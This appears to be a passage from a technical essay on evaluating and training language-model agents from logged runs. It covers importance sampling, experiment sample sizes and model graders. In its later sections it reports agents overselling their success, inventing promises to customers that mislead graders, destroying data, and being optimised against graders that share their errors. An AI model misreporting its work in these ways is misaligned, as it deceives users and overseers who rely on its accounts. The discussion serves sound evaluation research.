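The old policy succeeded in 36% of the 1,000 runs, and the estimate for the new one is 670 / 1,000, or 67%. Most of that estimate comes from the 100 runs that converted the amounts. If five more of those runs had failed by chance, the estimate would have dropped by 3 percentage points.

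When some rewards arrive during the run, the *per-decision* form gives a less noisy estimate. It weights the reward at step *t*, written rₜ, only by the choices made up to then:

estimate = (1/N) Σ over runs Σₜ (ρ₁ ⋯ ρₜ) · rₜ

Later choices can't affect an earlier reward, and their ratios average 1, because Σₐ π_b(a | h) · πₑ(a | h) / π_b(a | h) = Σₐ πₑ(a | h) = 1. Leaving them out removes noise without changing the expected result. This helps if the agent gets a reward for passing tests at step 15, but if the only reward is for a merge after the last step, both forms give the same answer.

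A *doubly robust* estimate adds a model that predicts outcomes. Let Q̂(h, a) be the predicted total reward from here on if the agent takes action *a* in context *h* and then follows the new policy. The predicted value of the context is V̂(h) = Σₐ πₑ(a | h) · Q̂(h, a). For a single decision with reward *r*, the estimate for each run is:

V̂(h) + ρ · [r − Q̂(h, a)]

The second term corrects the prediction by its weighted error on the logged run. Suppose the model predicts that converting the amounts succeeds 80% of the time, when the true rate is 90%, and is right about the other two actions. Its prediction for the new policy is 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 61%. The average outcome of the 100 runs that converted the amounts was 0.1 higher than predicted, and each of these runs has a weight of 6, so the correction is 100 × 6 × 0.1 / 1,000 = 6 points. The total is again 67%.

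The method gets its name because the estimate is right on average if either the weights or the predictions are correct. With correct predictions the errors average zero, so wrong weights do no harm, and with correct weights the errors in the predictions cancel. Jiang and Li (2015), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, extended this to a sequence of decisions. Starting from zero after the last step and working backwards, the estimate Dₜ at each step is:

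Dₜ = V̂(hₜ) + ρₜ · [rₜ + Dₜ₊₁ − Q̂(hₜ, aₜ)]

The main benefit for an agent with known action probabilities is less noise, because the weights now multiply only the prediction errors. But the weight on an error at step 100 is still a product of 100 ratios.

### The cost of a long run

As a rule of thumb, N logged runs provide about as much information as N / E_b[w²] runs of the new policy, where E_b[w²] is the second moment of the weights, or the average of their squares. It is 1 if the two policies are identical and larger if they differ. In the example with one decision, the second moment is 0.6 × 0.5² + 0.1 × 6² + 0.3 × 0.33² ≈ 3.8, so the 1,000 logged runs provide about as much information as 264 runs of the new policy.

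If each step's ratio has a second moment of 1.05, whatever happened before it, the second moment of the whole run's weight is 1.05 multiplied by itself once per step:

| Steps in the run | Second moment | Logged runs worth one run of the new policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| 10 | 1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 50 | 1.05⁵⁰ ≈ 11 | 11 |
| 100 | 1.05¹⁰⁰ ≈ 131 | 131 |
| 200 | 1.05²⁰⁰ ≈ 17,300 | 17,300 |

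A second moment of 1.05 is a modest change, roughly what happens when an agent that chose evenly between two actions starts choosing one of them 61% of the time. After 100 such steps, a typical run has a weight of about 0.08, and fewer than 2% of runs account for about half of the total weight. A small sample will often contain none of these runs, and the estimate will then be far too low.

*Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (2018) named this problem. *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* (2019) proved that, under mild assumptions, the variance grows exponentially with the length of the run. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) gives an example of the problem with only two actions, which shows that language models' huge range of possible actions isn't the cause.

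### Ways to reduce the noise

The simplest remedy is to clip the weights at some maximum. This limits the influence of any one run, but it discounts most heavily the runs most typical of the new policy. In the invoice example, clipping the weights at 3 would lower the estimate from 67% to 40%.

A developer can also **treat a whole step as a single action**. An agent may write hundreds of tokens in one step, and much of the variation in them is irrelevant, such as the name of a variable. Multiplying the token probabilities treats two versions of the same edit as different actions. Comparing how often each policy makes any edit of that kind averages out the irrelevant variation and can only lower the variance. This assumes that all edits of that kind have the same consequences, and estimating their combined probability may require many samples from each policy.

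**Value models** avoid the weights by using V̂ at the start of each job as the estimate. This stops the noise from multiplying but leaves errors in the predictions uncorrected. If the old agent hardly ever converted amounts, the model has little data for predicting what happens when the new one does. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* notes that methods that avoid the curse need values that are easy to estimate, as they are when there are few possible states. A coding agent has many possible states, since it rarely encounters the same context twice.

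**State-distribution methods**, the approach in *Breaking the Curse of Horizon*, weight each step by how much more often the new policy visits the state *s* where it occurs:

average reward per step = E_b[ (dₑ(s) / d_b(s)) · ρ · r ]

Here dₑ(s) and d_b(s) are the shares of time the new and old policies spend in state *s*. In a warehouse, many routes lead a robot to the same shelf, so the method uses one ratio for the shelf instead of one for every turn on the way. A language-model agent bases its actions on its entire history. If the state is that history, only one sequence of actions leads to it, and the ratio dₑ / d_b becomes the same long product as before. The method helps only if a short summary, perhaps the current code and test results, contains everything that affects what happens next.

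The most dependable option is to **keep the new policy close to the old one**. The amount by which the per-step second moment exceeds 1 grows with the square of the policy change, so halving the change at each step reduces this excess from 0.05 to 0.0125. Over 100 steps, that reduces the second moment from 131 to 3.5. This is another reason for Cursor's short training cycles, although each log can then support only a small change.

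### Tests on language-model agents

Few studies have tried these methods on language-model agents, and hardly any have used runs with real users. Frauen and colleagues list evaluating agents from logs as an open problem. *Off-Policy Evaluation from Logged Human Feedback* (2024) used people's rankings of one model's responses to estimate how well another model would match their preferences, but didn't cover long runs.

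Liu and colleagues compared several estimators on four benchmarks in which agents answer questions, do science experiments, carry out household tasks or shop online. Their own method trains a *world model* on logged runs to predict what the environment would return after each action, then lets the new agent act in this simulation. They scored each method on how well it ranked versions of an agent, from −1 (exactly backwards) to +1 (perfect).

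| Method | Average rank correlation | Lowest of six tests |
|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling | −0.61 | −0.90 |
| Importance sampling, divided by the total weight | +0.48 | 0.00 |
| Doubly robust | −0.15 | −0.90 |
| Fitted value model | +0.10 | −0.21 |
| World model | +0.82 | +0.67 |

The weighted methods failed even with the old policy's true probabilities. The probability ratios spanned roughly 16 to 30 orders of magnitude, so a single run could determine the result. Liu and colleagues attribute some of the good scores in the second row to numbers too small for the computer to represent.

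The world model's result is encouraging but less impressive than it looks. Five of the six tests ranked only five versions of one agent, which took random actions 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the time. Anyone who assumed that more random actions make an agent worse would presumably have ranked most of them correctly. A vendor usually has to choose between two competent agents, which is much harder.

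*Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* used a deployed agent. It reduced the agent's many possible replies to a few decisions about tools and style, which keeps the weights manageable. Based on the logs, heavy tool use would raise the average reward but harm some users, especially those who knew little about health and were confident in their own abilities. The pilot had only seven users and 280 rated turns, so any subgroup result depends on very few people.

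### Random assignment, staggered releases and branching

When a log can't answer the question, a developer can look for variation that confounders didn't cause, or create it.

| Source of variation | What it compares | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | Jobs or users that chance gave different models | Users switch models or hold back tasks |
| Staggered release | Groups that got a model at different times | The groups were already changing at different rates |
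| Branching | Two continuations of the same run | The developer can't copy the people involved |

A vendor can assign jobs at random and still route by difficulty, as long as every model has some chance of getting each job. Suppose half the jobs are hard, and a router gives the larger model 90% of the hard jobs and 10% of the easy ones. To estimate how the larger model would do on all of them, the vendor weights its outcomes by 1 / 0.9 on hard jobs and 1 / 0.1 on easy ones. The second moment of the weights is 0.5 / 0.9 + 0.5 / 0.1 ≈ 5.6, so 1,000 routed jobs give about as precise an estimate as 180 jobs all given to the larger model. The second moment doesn't grow with the length of the run, because the router makes only one random choice per job. *Causal LLM Routing* (2025) trains a router on ordinary logs, but that requires the recorded context to include whatever drove the earlier choices.

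When users can pick their own model, a vendor can randomise which model is the default. Suppose 40% of users who get the new model as their default use it, compared with 10% of other users, and the first group's merge rate is 1.5 percentage points higher. If the default affects merges only through the model people use, the new model's effect is 1.5 / (0.40 − 0.10) = 5 percentage points. This estimate applies only to people who go along with the default. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, almost three times as many people matched the model to the task as went along with the default.

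Jin and Syrgkanis (2026), in *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, show how to evaluate candidate models with a small randomised experiment. The developer uses the experiment to learn r\*(x, m), the average score that users give output *m* in context *x*, then runs every candidate model on stored contexts and averages the predicted scores of its outputs. Jin and Syrgkanis prove that the experiment and these model runs are together enough to estimate each model's value. Adding the ordinary log can make the estimate more precise but can't replace the randomisation.

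They tested this by choosing a model to summarise each news article in a set and measuring how far the chosen model's score fell short of the best model's. With 20 randomised outcomes, the shortfall was 0.0170 using the experiment alone and 0.0128 after adding 2,000 logged outcomes. With 200 randomised outcomes, the experiment alone did slightly better, at 0.0121. When the predictions came from the experiment alone, the doubly robust correction nearly doubled the error in estimating models' average scores, because it relied on so few outcomes. They created both the log and the experiment from stored summaries, so the test involved no live users.

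The proof covers only single responses. In a longer job, the user's second message depends on the agent's first reply, so the logged message may make no sense as an answer to a new agent. *Shadow Replay Punishes the Model That Would Have Changed the Conversation* (tianpan.co, 2026) calls this kind of replay "a one-turn evaluation with extra noise".

**Staggered releases** let a vendor compare how outcomes change over the same period in a group that got an agent and a group that didn't. Sarkar's study looked at 24 organisations that already used Cursor when its agent became the default, and eight that didn't use Cursor. Merged pull requests in the first group rose 39% relative to the trend in the second, with no significant change in reverts. This method removes the effect of any fixed difference between the groups, but it assumes that they would otherwise have changed at the same rate. Firms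 that adopt new tools early may have been growing faster already, and with only eight firms for comparison, one unusual firm could change the estimate a lot.

The timing of adoption can be a confounder too, since a developer may start using an agent because a busy project is about to begin. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026) compared projects that adopted agents at different times with similar projects that hadn't, and found gains mainly where the agent was the project's first AI tool. The measured effect also depends on the outcome chosen. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, which used matched comparisons among more than 100,000 developers, found that three generations of AI tools raised commits by a cumulative 180% but the number of projects by only 50%.

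If everyone gets a new model on the same day, there is no later group to compare them with. *Identifying Model Quality Effects on User Engagement* (2026) instead uses the fact that a new model improves some abilities more than others. For example, if it gets better at spreadsheets but not at email, the vendor can check whether engagement rises more among people who mainly use it for spreadsheets. The method recovered 81–88% of the effects planted in synthetic data, but it hasn't been tested on real users yet.

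**Branching** comes closest to answering the original question. The developer restores the state of a run just before one step, has the agent take a different action, and lets it finish. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Rollout Replay*, used this to train a coding model with 14 billion parameters. In each run, they picked up to four steps where the model was uncertain, favouring steps that changed something. The advantage at each of these steps was the original run's reward minus the new branch's:

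Âₜ = R(original run) − R(branch from step t)

The current model produces both continuations, so the estimate doesn't require a long product of ratios. But a single comparison is noisy. If the original action leads to success 60% of the time and the alternative 40%, the estimated advantage will be +1 in 36% of comparisons, 0 in 48% and −1 in 16%. Even so, the trained model solved 41.7% of SWE-bench Verified tasks, compared with 36.7% for GRPO given the same training time on the same hardware.

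The gain from branching shrinks as restoring a run takes more resources. In a smaller test, branching scored 36.2% and GRPO 33.4%. When Li and colleagues doubled the resources needed to restore and replay a run, branching fell to 34.8%. At four times the original amount, it scored 33.2% and no longer had an advantage over GRPO.

Developers can also use branching to find out which step caused a failure, but redrawing a step also reruns the later ones. In a failed invoice run, redrawing a harmless opening step may rescue the run just because the agent gets another chance to avoid the bad rewrite at step 12. In *Causal Agent Replay*, Shah (2026) therefore looks for the last step where redrawing still clearly changes the outcome. This method found the right step in an artificial problem with a known cause. It can miss failures that need two separate mistakes, so for those Shah uses a method that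 divides the blame between steps but needs more computation.

A developer can change what the agent sees instead of what it does. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) removes one document from a search agent's results and replays the run from there, once for each of the ten documents at every search step. Shah notes that hosted models can give different answers even at settings meant to remove randomness, so any difference in a single replay could still be chance.

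All of this works for code in an isolated copy, but a developer can't restore a customer to the moment before they read an email. A language model could play the customer in both branches, but *The Illusion of Intervention* (2026) warns that this can bring confounding back, because the simulated customer may change in unstated ways depending on what the agent does. If the agent uses technical language in only one branch, for instance, the model may play a more expert customer there. The two branches will then differ in their customers as well as in the agent's actions.

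## How much data it takes to see an improvement

Assigning jobs at random to two versions of an agent removes confounding, but one version may still score higher by chance. A vendor can more easily tell a real improvement from chance when the true difference is large, outcomes vary little and there are many independent jobs.

### False alarms, power and the rule of 16

Suppose the vendor gives each version *n* jobs and compares how often users keep the edits. By convention, a difference is *statistically significant* if two equally good versions would differ by at least that much in no more than 5% of tests. A significant difference between equally good versions is a *false alarm*. A test's *power* is the probability that it gives a significant result if the versions really differ by a stated amount. Most experimenters aim for 80% power, which leaves a 20% chance of missing the difference.

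Lehr (1992), in *Sixteen S-Squared over D-Squared*, offered a formula for the required sample that is simple enough to memorise. For a yes-or-no outcome with rate *p* and a true difference *d*, each group needs:

n ≈ 16 · p(1 − p) / d²

The 16 comes from how much the measured difference varies by chance. Its standard error, the typical size of that variation, is √(2p(1 − p)/n). A measured difference is significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. If the true difference were exactly that large, the measured one would fall short half the time. To exceed the threshold 80% of the time, the true difference has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, so:

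d = (1.96 + 0.84) · √(2p(1 − p)/n)

Squaring both sides and solving for *n* gives 15.7 · p(1 − p)/d², which Lehr rounds up.

The formula also gives the smallest effect a test can reliably detect, d ≈ 4√(p(1 − p)/n). With 1,000 jobs per group and a rate of 60%, this is 6.2 percentage points. Detecting half that difference takes four times as many jobs.

The table applies the rule to three signals, with assumed starting rates.

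| Illustration | Difference | Needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| Kept edits rise by 2.28%, from 60% to 61.4% | 1.37 points | 20,500 edits |
| Reverts fall from 2% to 1.8% | 0.2 points | 78,000 merged changes |
| Renewals rise from 90% to 91% | 1 point | 14,400 customers |

The first row uses the change that Cursor reported for Composer. If Cursor meant percentage points, 7,400 edits per group would be enough, and a popular coding agent produces that many very quickly. The renewal test needs 28,800 paying customers in total, which few vendors have. A vendor with 1,000 customers could reliably detect only a change of about 5.4 points or more.

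### Many runs from the same customer

The rule treats every job as a separate piece of evidence. Fifty jobs from one customer are worth less than that, because they share a codebase, reviewers and habits. Let *m* be the number of jobs per customer and *r* the correlation between the outcomes of two jobs from the same customer. If each customer uses only one version during the test, the required sample grows by a factor of:

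1 + (m − 1)r

With 50 jobs per customer and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 5.9, so the test of kept edits needs about 121,000 edits per group, from 2,400 customers. A correlation of 0.1 is not extreme, since it means individual customers' rates typically differ from the 60% average by about 15 percentage points.

Collecting more jobs from the same customers soon adds little. Fifty jobs from one customer give as much information as 8.5 independent jobs, 500 give as much as 9.8, and no number gives more than ten independent jobs would.

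A vendor that ignores the correlation will also get far more false alarms. In this example, 42% of tests comparing equally good versions would appear significant, rather than 5%. The same problem affected the studies of how long merged code survives. A vendor can check for this problem by simulating A/A tests, in which both groups get the same version, so any significant difference is a false alarm. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Monte Carlo Simulations in A/B Testing* (2024) shows how to run thousands of these simulations.

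*All about Sample-Size Calculations for A/B Testing* (Zhou, Lu and Shallah, 2023) reports a case at Apple where the standard formula gave a test length of one week, but accounting for repeated sessions raised it to four. In one of the paper's simulations, users averaged five sessions each, with a correlation that works out at about 0.1. The required number of sessions rose by 53%, rather than the 40% that the factor above predicts, because some users had many more sessions than others. Sessions are probably spread even more unevenly among users of agents.

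Randomising each job instead of each customer avoids most of this, because every customer then has jobs in both groups and the differences between customers cancel out. But the two versions would work on the same code and affect each other's results. Randomising by job also can't help with renewals, because each customer makes one decision about the whole product.

### Revenue and other uneven metrics

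A yes-or-no outcome can vary only so much, but one customer may spend a thousand times as much as another. Lehr's rule for such metrics depends on the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the average:

n ≈ 16 · (coefficient of variation)² / (relative change)²

When 60% of edits are kept, the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) is 0.8. In *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, Lewis and Rao (2013) analysed 25 online advertising experiments, most of which reached hundreds of thousands of people or more, and found that the coefficient was typically about 10 for sales to individual customers. In a typical retail campaign, the average person spent $7 during the test, with a standard deviation of $75. The advertising cost $0.14 per person, so with a 50% profit margin, it had to raise sales by $0.35 per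 person to earn a 25% return.

Detecting a 5% increase in sales takes 16 × 75² / 0.35², or about 735,000 people per group. Only three of the 25 experiments could reliably distinguish a 50% return from breaking even. Detecting a 5% relative increase in kept edits takes about 4,300 edits.

Advertising is a hard case because each ad is cheap and needs only a tiny effect to pay for itself. A much better agent could change customer spending by more than 5%. But if spending has a coefficient of variation of 10, detecting even a 20% rise in revenue would take 40,000 customers per group.

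A small example shows why. A vendor has 990 customers who each spend $100 a month and ten who each spend $50,000. It divides them at random into two groups of 500 and assigns a different agent to each group. The ten large customers split evenly only about a quarter of the time. If six land in one group and four in the other, the first group's average revenue is 40% higher before either agent has done anything.

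The formula becomes less reliable with such data because it assumes that the group averages follow a bell curve. *Beyond Normality* (2025) calculates how large a sample must be for a standard test's false-alarm rate to be close to the stated rate. In one example, the minimum sample size is 31,422.

### Using data from before the test

Much of the variation between customers was there before the test began, and a vendor can subtract the predictable part. Deng, Xu and colleagues, in *Improving the Sensitivity of Online Controlled Experiments by Utilizing Pre-Experiment Data*, call their version of this CUPED. If Y is a customer's outcome during the test, X is a measurement from before it and X̄ is the average of X over all customers, the adjusted outcome is:

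Y − θ(X − X̄), where θ = cov(X, Y) / var(X)

Suppose a customer kept 80% of edits in the month before the test, when the average was 60%, and θ is 0.85. If the customer keeps 82% during the test, the adjusted figure is 82 − 0.85 × 20 = 65%. Random assignment makes the average of X the same in both groups apart from chance, so the adjustment doesn't bias the comparison. The adjustment multiplies the variance by 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between X and Y. At Bing, Deng and colleagues cut the variance by about half, so they could run a test with half the users or in half the time.

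CUPED can recover much of the precision lost to repeated runs from the same customer. In the example with 50 jobs per customer, suppose each customer's underlying rate stays the same and the vendor also has 50 jobs for each one from before the test. The correlation between the two periods is then about 0.85, and CUPED removes 72% of the variance. The vendor needs about 680 customers per group instead of 2,400.

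The benefit falls quickly as the correlation weakens, and a correlation of 0.3 removes only 9% of the variance. *Improving Sensitivity in A/B Tests* (2025) notes that many experiments have no earlier data, or only data unrelated to the metric. New customers have no history with the product, and a customer's last renewal doesn't help predict the next one if everyone in the test renewed last time. Lewis and Rao had already adjusted for past sales where they could, and the median experiment still gave a 95% interval for the return about 100 percentage points wide.

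The vendor also has to measure X before the test starts. If it adjusted for how many jobs customers ran during the test, and the better agent attracted more jobs, the adjustment could remove part of the improvement.

### Learning from gains too small to confirm

A developer can train on real work without confirming that each new version is better. Confirming that requires comparing the average results of two versions, whereas a training update uses differences among one version's runs. Each update is very noisy, but the noise points in a different direction each time, while the useful part keeps pointing the same way.

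McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, worked out how much progress to expect from one update calculated from a batch of B examples:

progress = maximum progress / (1 + N/B)

N is the *noise scale*, which measures how much the best update differs from one example to another. When B equals N, an update makes half as much progress as one without noise. The formula predicted the largest useful batch size to within about a factor of ten on tasks ranging from image recognition to the video game Dota 2.

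The table shows what it would take to make as much progress as ten noise-free updates, if the noise scale were 20,000 jobs.

| Jobs per update | Updates needed | Total jobs | Time with 5-hour cycles | Time with 3-week cycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 210 | 210,000 | 44 days | 12 years |
| 20,000 | 20 | 400,000 | 4 days | 14 months |
| 200,000 | 11 | 2.2 million | 2 days | 8 months |

Small batches use fewer jobs in total, but they are practical only when feedback is fast. This helps explain why Jackson and colleagues use large batches even with five-hour cycles.

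Suppose each version of a coding agent raises the share of kept edits by 0.05 percentage points, starting from 60%. Confirming one such gain would take about 15 million edits per group. With a new version every five hours, the total gain reaches 2 points after 40 versions, or just over eight days. Comparing the latest version with the one from the start of that period takes only 9,600 edits per group. A developer can therefore train continuously and test the accumulated change, as long as it keeps serving an old version to some users. The same comparison would also reveal a steady decline too small to see in any one release.

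Nie and colleagues similarly found that preference labels that each came from one annotator were good enough to train a reward model but too noisy to show most of its improvement. The model's accuracy rose only from 59.0% to 60.2% when tested against other single-annotator labels, but from 66.8% to 71.0% on pairs where three annotators agreed.

This works only if the errors average out. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analysed rewards that sometimes fail good answers and pass bad ones at random. What matters in their theory is:

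J = P(reward | good) − P(reward | bad)

If J is positive, noise slows learning but doesn't change the final result. If J is zero, the model learns nothing, and if J is negative, the model gets worse. Experiments on programming tasks with deliberately corrupted rewards showed the same switch from improvement to decline at zero. In the earlier illustration with performance fixes, merges had a J of about 0.33. The gap in average reward between good and bad work is then a third of what a perfect reward would give, so measuring it equally well takes roughly nine times as many runs.

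Real errors tend to be less random. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, corrected 600 database tasks and found that 62% had contained annotation errors. Training on the uncorrected tasks gave 5–12% lower accuracy. A wrong reference answer rewards the same mistake on every attempt, so more attempts only reinforce the mistake. A reviewer who is sometimes careless resembles Rad and colleagues' random noise, while one who always approves code with long comments is more like a wrong reference answer.

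More data can stop helping for reasons other than bad labels. *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) explains that correlated examples and changing conditions leave some noise that larger batches don't remove. Developers sometimes reduce noise with a critic, a model that predicts how a run will turn out, but larger batches can't correct the errors the critic introduces, according to *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026).

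### Many versions, early stopping and novelty

The more versions a vendor tests, the more likely it is that one will look better by chance. The 5% false-alarm rate covers differences in both directions, so a version that is no better has a 2.5% chance of looking significantly better. If a vendor tests 20 such versions, the chance that at least one looks better is 1 − 0.975²⁰, or about 40%. A vendor that tested a new version every five hours would see about 44 false improvements a year if none of the versions were better. A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but requires more data. Lowering the false-alarm rate to 1% raises the 16 in Lehr's formula to 23.5.

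Small tests also exaggerate the gains they find. With 1,000 independent edits per group, a true gain of 1.37 points has only about a 9% chance of producing a significant improvement. To be significant, the measured gain has to exceed 4.3 points, more than three times the true gain. About one in 20 significant results would even show a loss. *Rewarding Noise* (2026) argues that companies can encourage this exaggeration by rewarding teams for measured gains, because a team can then benefit from running many imprecise tests and launching the changes that scored well by luck. Many short tests can still make sense for a vendor searching for a few very large improvements, as long as it retests the winners on new data.

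Stopping a test early also raises the false-alarm rate. If a vendor checks a test at ten evenly spaced times and stops at the first significant result, the rate is about 19% instead of 5%. To keep it near 5%, the vendor can fix the test's length in advance or require a result at about the 1% level at each check.

A significant difference may also be temporary. Users might give a new agent more work out of curiosity, or check its edits more carefully until they trust it. A week-long test like those of Nie and colleagues is too short to separate a lasting change from a reaction to something new. A vendor can check for this by keeping both groups in place and comparing the difference between them in the first week with the difference in the fourth.

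### Rare, costly failures

A test large enough to detect a gain on a common outcome may be far too small to detect a rise in a rare failure. Suppose each job involves one edit, and a new agent raises the share of edits kept from 60% to 61.4% but destroys a customer's data in one job in 10,000, up from one in 50,000. If a kept edit is worth $2 and a data loss costs $10,000, then over 10,000 jobs the new agent adds, on average, $280 in kept edits and $8,000 in damage.

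A test with 20,500 jobs per group has an 80% chance of detecting the gain. In that test, the new agent would be expected to cause about two data losses, with a 13% chance of causing none. Reliably detecting the increase in data losses would take about 150,000 jobs per group, using the average of the two failure rates in Lehr's formula.

Seeing no failures in a test doesn't rule out a low failure rate. If a failure doesn't occur in *n* independent jobs, the 95% upper limit on its rate is about 3/n. For 20,500 jobs the limit is about one in 6,800, so a test of that size with no data losses couldn't rule out a rate of one in 10,000. Ruling that out would take about 30,000 jobs with no losses, and more if many came from the same customers.

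A vendor can learn more from fewer jobs by recording the steps that can lead to a failure. For every database an agent destroys, it may run a hundred delete commands without first checking for a backup. The vendor can also simulate the dangerous situations thousands of times without risking anyone's data.

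## Grading past runs in hindsight

More jobs help a developer average out noise, but each job usually still ends in a single verdict, which may cover hundreds of steps. Suppose an agent makes 200 tool calls while fixing the invoice bug, and one is to a tool that doesn't exist. The agent gets an error message, recovers and finishes the fix. GRPO gives every step the run's advantage, so a successful run makes the bad call more probable too. Comparing the run with others hardly corrects this, because a mistake that wastes one step in 200 rarely makes a run fail.

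By the time the verdict arrives, the developer also has the error messages, test results and replies that followed each action. The developer can use this later information in three ways.

| Use | What the developer adds | Invoice example |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the goal | A request that the run did fulfil | The agent repaired the tax report instead, so the run becomes a success at repairing the tax report |
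| Adding a score | A grade for the run or for each step | A model reads the whole run and marks down the call to the missing tool |
| Supplying a correction | What the agent should have done | The programmer replies that amounts need converting first, and the agent trains to do that |

The last row includes the code that programmers leave in place, which Dong and colleagues train on, and the corrections that people make during a run.

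### Changing the goal

*Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) describes a beginner hockey player whose shot misses the net to the right. The shot would have scored if the net had been further to the right, so it is a good example of how to hit that spot.

Hindsight Experience Replay tests its method on a row of switches that an agent must set to a random target pattern, flipping one switch per step. The reward is −1 at every step until the pattern matches. With 40 switches there are about a trillion patterns, so an untrained agent practically never gets any other reward. The method stores each run twice, once with its original target and once with the pattern it ended on as the target, so a failed run counts as a success at reaching that final pattern. A standard algorithm could solve the problem with up to 13 switches on its own and up to 50 with the relabelled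 runs.

Relabelling works because the policy receives the goal as an input, so training on a relabelled run changes what the agent does when someone asks for the other goal. The goal affects the agent's choices but not how the switches respond, so the record is valid evidence about either goal. The learning algorithm has to accept off-policy data, since an agent with the other goal would have acted differently.

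Suppose a programmer asks an agent to fix the invoice totals, and it repairs a rounding error in the tax report instead. The agent's developer replaces the request with "fix the rounding error in the tax report" and trains on the run as a success, so the agent learns how to fix that kind of error when asked. If the developer kept the original request but raised the score because the agent had done something useful, the agent would learn to do easier related work whenever a request was hard.

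Training on a correctly relabelled run can still teach an agent bad habits. If the agent spent 40 steps on the invoice code before drifting to the tax report, those steps become part of a run labelled as a successful tax fix. Agents also tend to achieve easy things in failed runs, so relabelling mostly adds easy tasks. It helps more with the original task when what the agent achieved is a step towards it. *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses relabelling this way for robots that follow written instructions. It trains them on what they achieved while failing at a harder task, so that the progress carries over to the harder task.

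For language agents, someone has to write the new request. *AgentHER* (2026) accepts a new request only if the run's observations support every factual claim in it and two model judges are each confident enough that the run fulfils it. *Improving Language Agents through BREW* (2025) has a model write a new task to fit a failed run, then has the agent attempt that task from scratch. About half of the failed runs turn into successes. If the new attempt fails, the new task may not have matched the original run, or the agent may have been lucky the first time.

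### How well model graders agree with people

A developer can also keep the goal and have a language model grade the finished run. Grading each step is harder than grading the result. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) tests graders on agents that operate a computer. For each step, the grader must decide which part of the task the step was aimed at, whether that part was feasible at the time, and whether the step made progress.

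Baumann and colleagues checked the success scores in SWE-chat, which run from 0 to 100. Two of the researchers independently scored 90 sessions. They ranked the sessions similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.76, but their agreement on the scores themselves was only 0.50, where 1 means identical scores. They then produced reference scores for 100 sessions by averaging their individual scores, after discussing any that differed by more than 20 points. Of the ten models tested, Claude Sonnet 4.6 agreed best with these reference scores, at 0.60.

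That doesn't mean the model was better than a person, because an average of two people's scores is less noisy than one person's. If the researchers' errors were independent, a third equally reliable person would reach about 0.57. The model was about as good as another person, or slightly worse, since the researchers chose it for its results on these same sessions. A different model, used to label users' pushback, was less reliable and matched the reference on whether a message was pushback 79% of the time, whereas two people agreed 94% of the time.

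Graders can do better with narrower questions. In *ClawTrack* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 and human experts scored 50 single turns on four criteria, using instructions written for each task. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.85 between the model and the experts and 0.87 among the experts. But 50 turns is a small sample, and in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026), the grader agreed with people less about the process than about the outcome in all three settings.

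Human labels are not entirely reliable either. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), pairs of annotators agreed 88.4% of the time on whether a phone agent had succeeded (a kappa of about 0.77). For *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, an expert rechecked 30 runs from an existing human-labelled benchmark and found that 8 had been wrongly labelled as successes. In one of these, the agent had to find an item pictured with a desktop screenshot but chose one with a mobile screenshot.

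### What graders miss

Agreement figures can also hide the kinds of fault a grader never detects. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, planted single faults, such as a refund without the required eligibility check, in correct runs of a simulated support desk. Four of the six kinds of fault left the agent's final reply unchanged. A grader that read only the request and the reply failed to detect these four kinds. It flagged 34% to 76% of the runs containing them, depending on the kind, but it flagged the matching clean runs just as often.

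When told to check each step, the same model flagged all 200 of these faults and none of 100 clean runs. With only 100 clean runs, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3.6%. At that rate, if 5% of real runs had a fault, about 40% of the model's flags would be wrong. Real agents' faults may also be harder to spot than planted ones.

Even the step-by-step grader was often misled by a **persuasive summary**. When the agent's reply included an invented promise to the customer, the grader flagged only 18% of cases, and nearly all of those involved the same one of the four promises used. An analysis by the research group Transluce, cited by Baumann and colleagues, found that agents oversold their success in 1.8% of SWE-chat sessions. A developer can have the grader check each claim in the summary against the tool results, or remove the summary before grading the steps.

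**Outcome bias** means judging a decision by how it turned out instead of by what was known at the time. SWE-chat instructs its grader to "weigh the ending heavily", which is reasonable for scoring a whole session. But a developer who applied that score to every step would penalize good early work for one later mistake.

Telling the grader to ignore how a run ended may not work. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) studied graders that see an earlier score, along with other details of a previous attempt. It tested remedies in one case, where neither step-by-step reasoning nor an explicit warning reduced the anchoring effect. In an example from *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), a grader inspected a database and confirmed that all 200 rows had moved correctly, but still failed the run after reading a false assessment attributed to an expert. An outcome, unlike that assessment,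 is real evidence, but a grader so easily swayed could easily find fault with every step of a change that someone later reverted.

Finally, a grader may **share the agent's errors**. Suppose 40 of 100 runs fail, and the grader judges 95 runs correctly but passes five of the failures because it misreads a tax rule the same way the agent did. Its kappa with people would be 0.89, better than most of the figures above, but training on its grades would reward that misreading every time. Such shared errors matter more when an agent is optimised against the grader.

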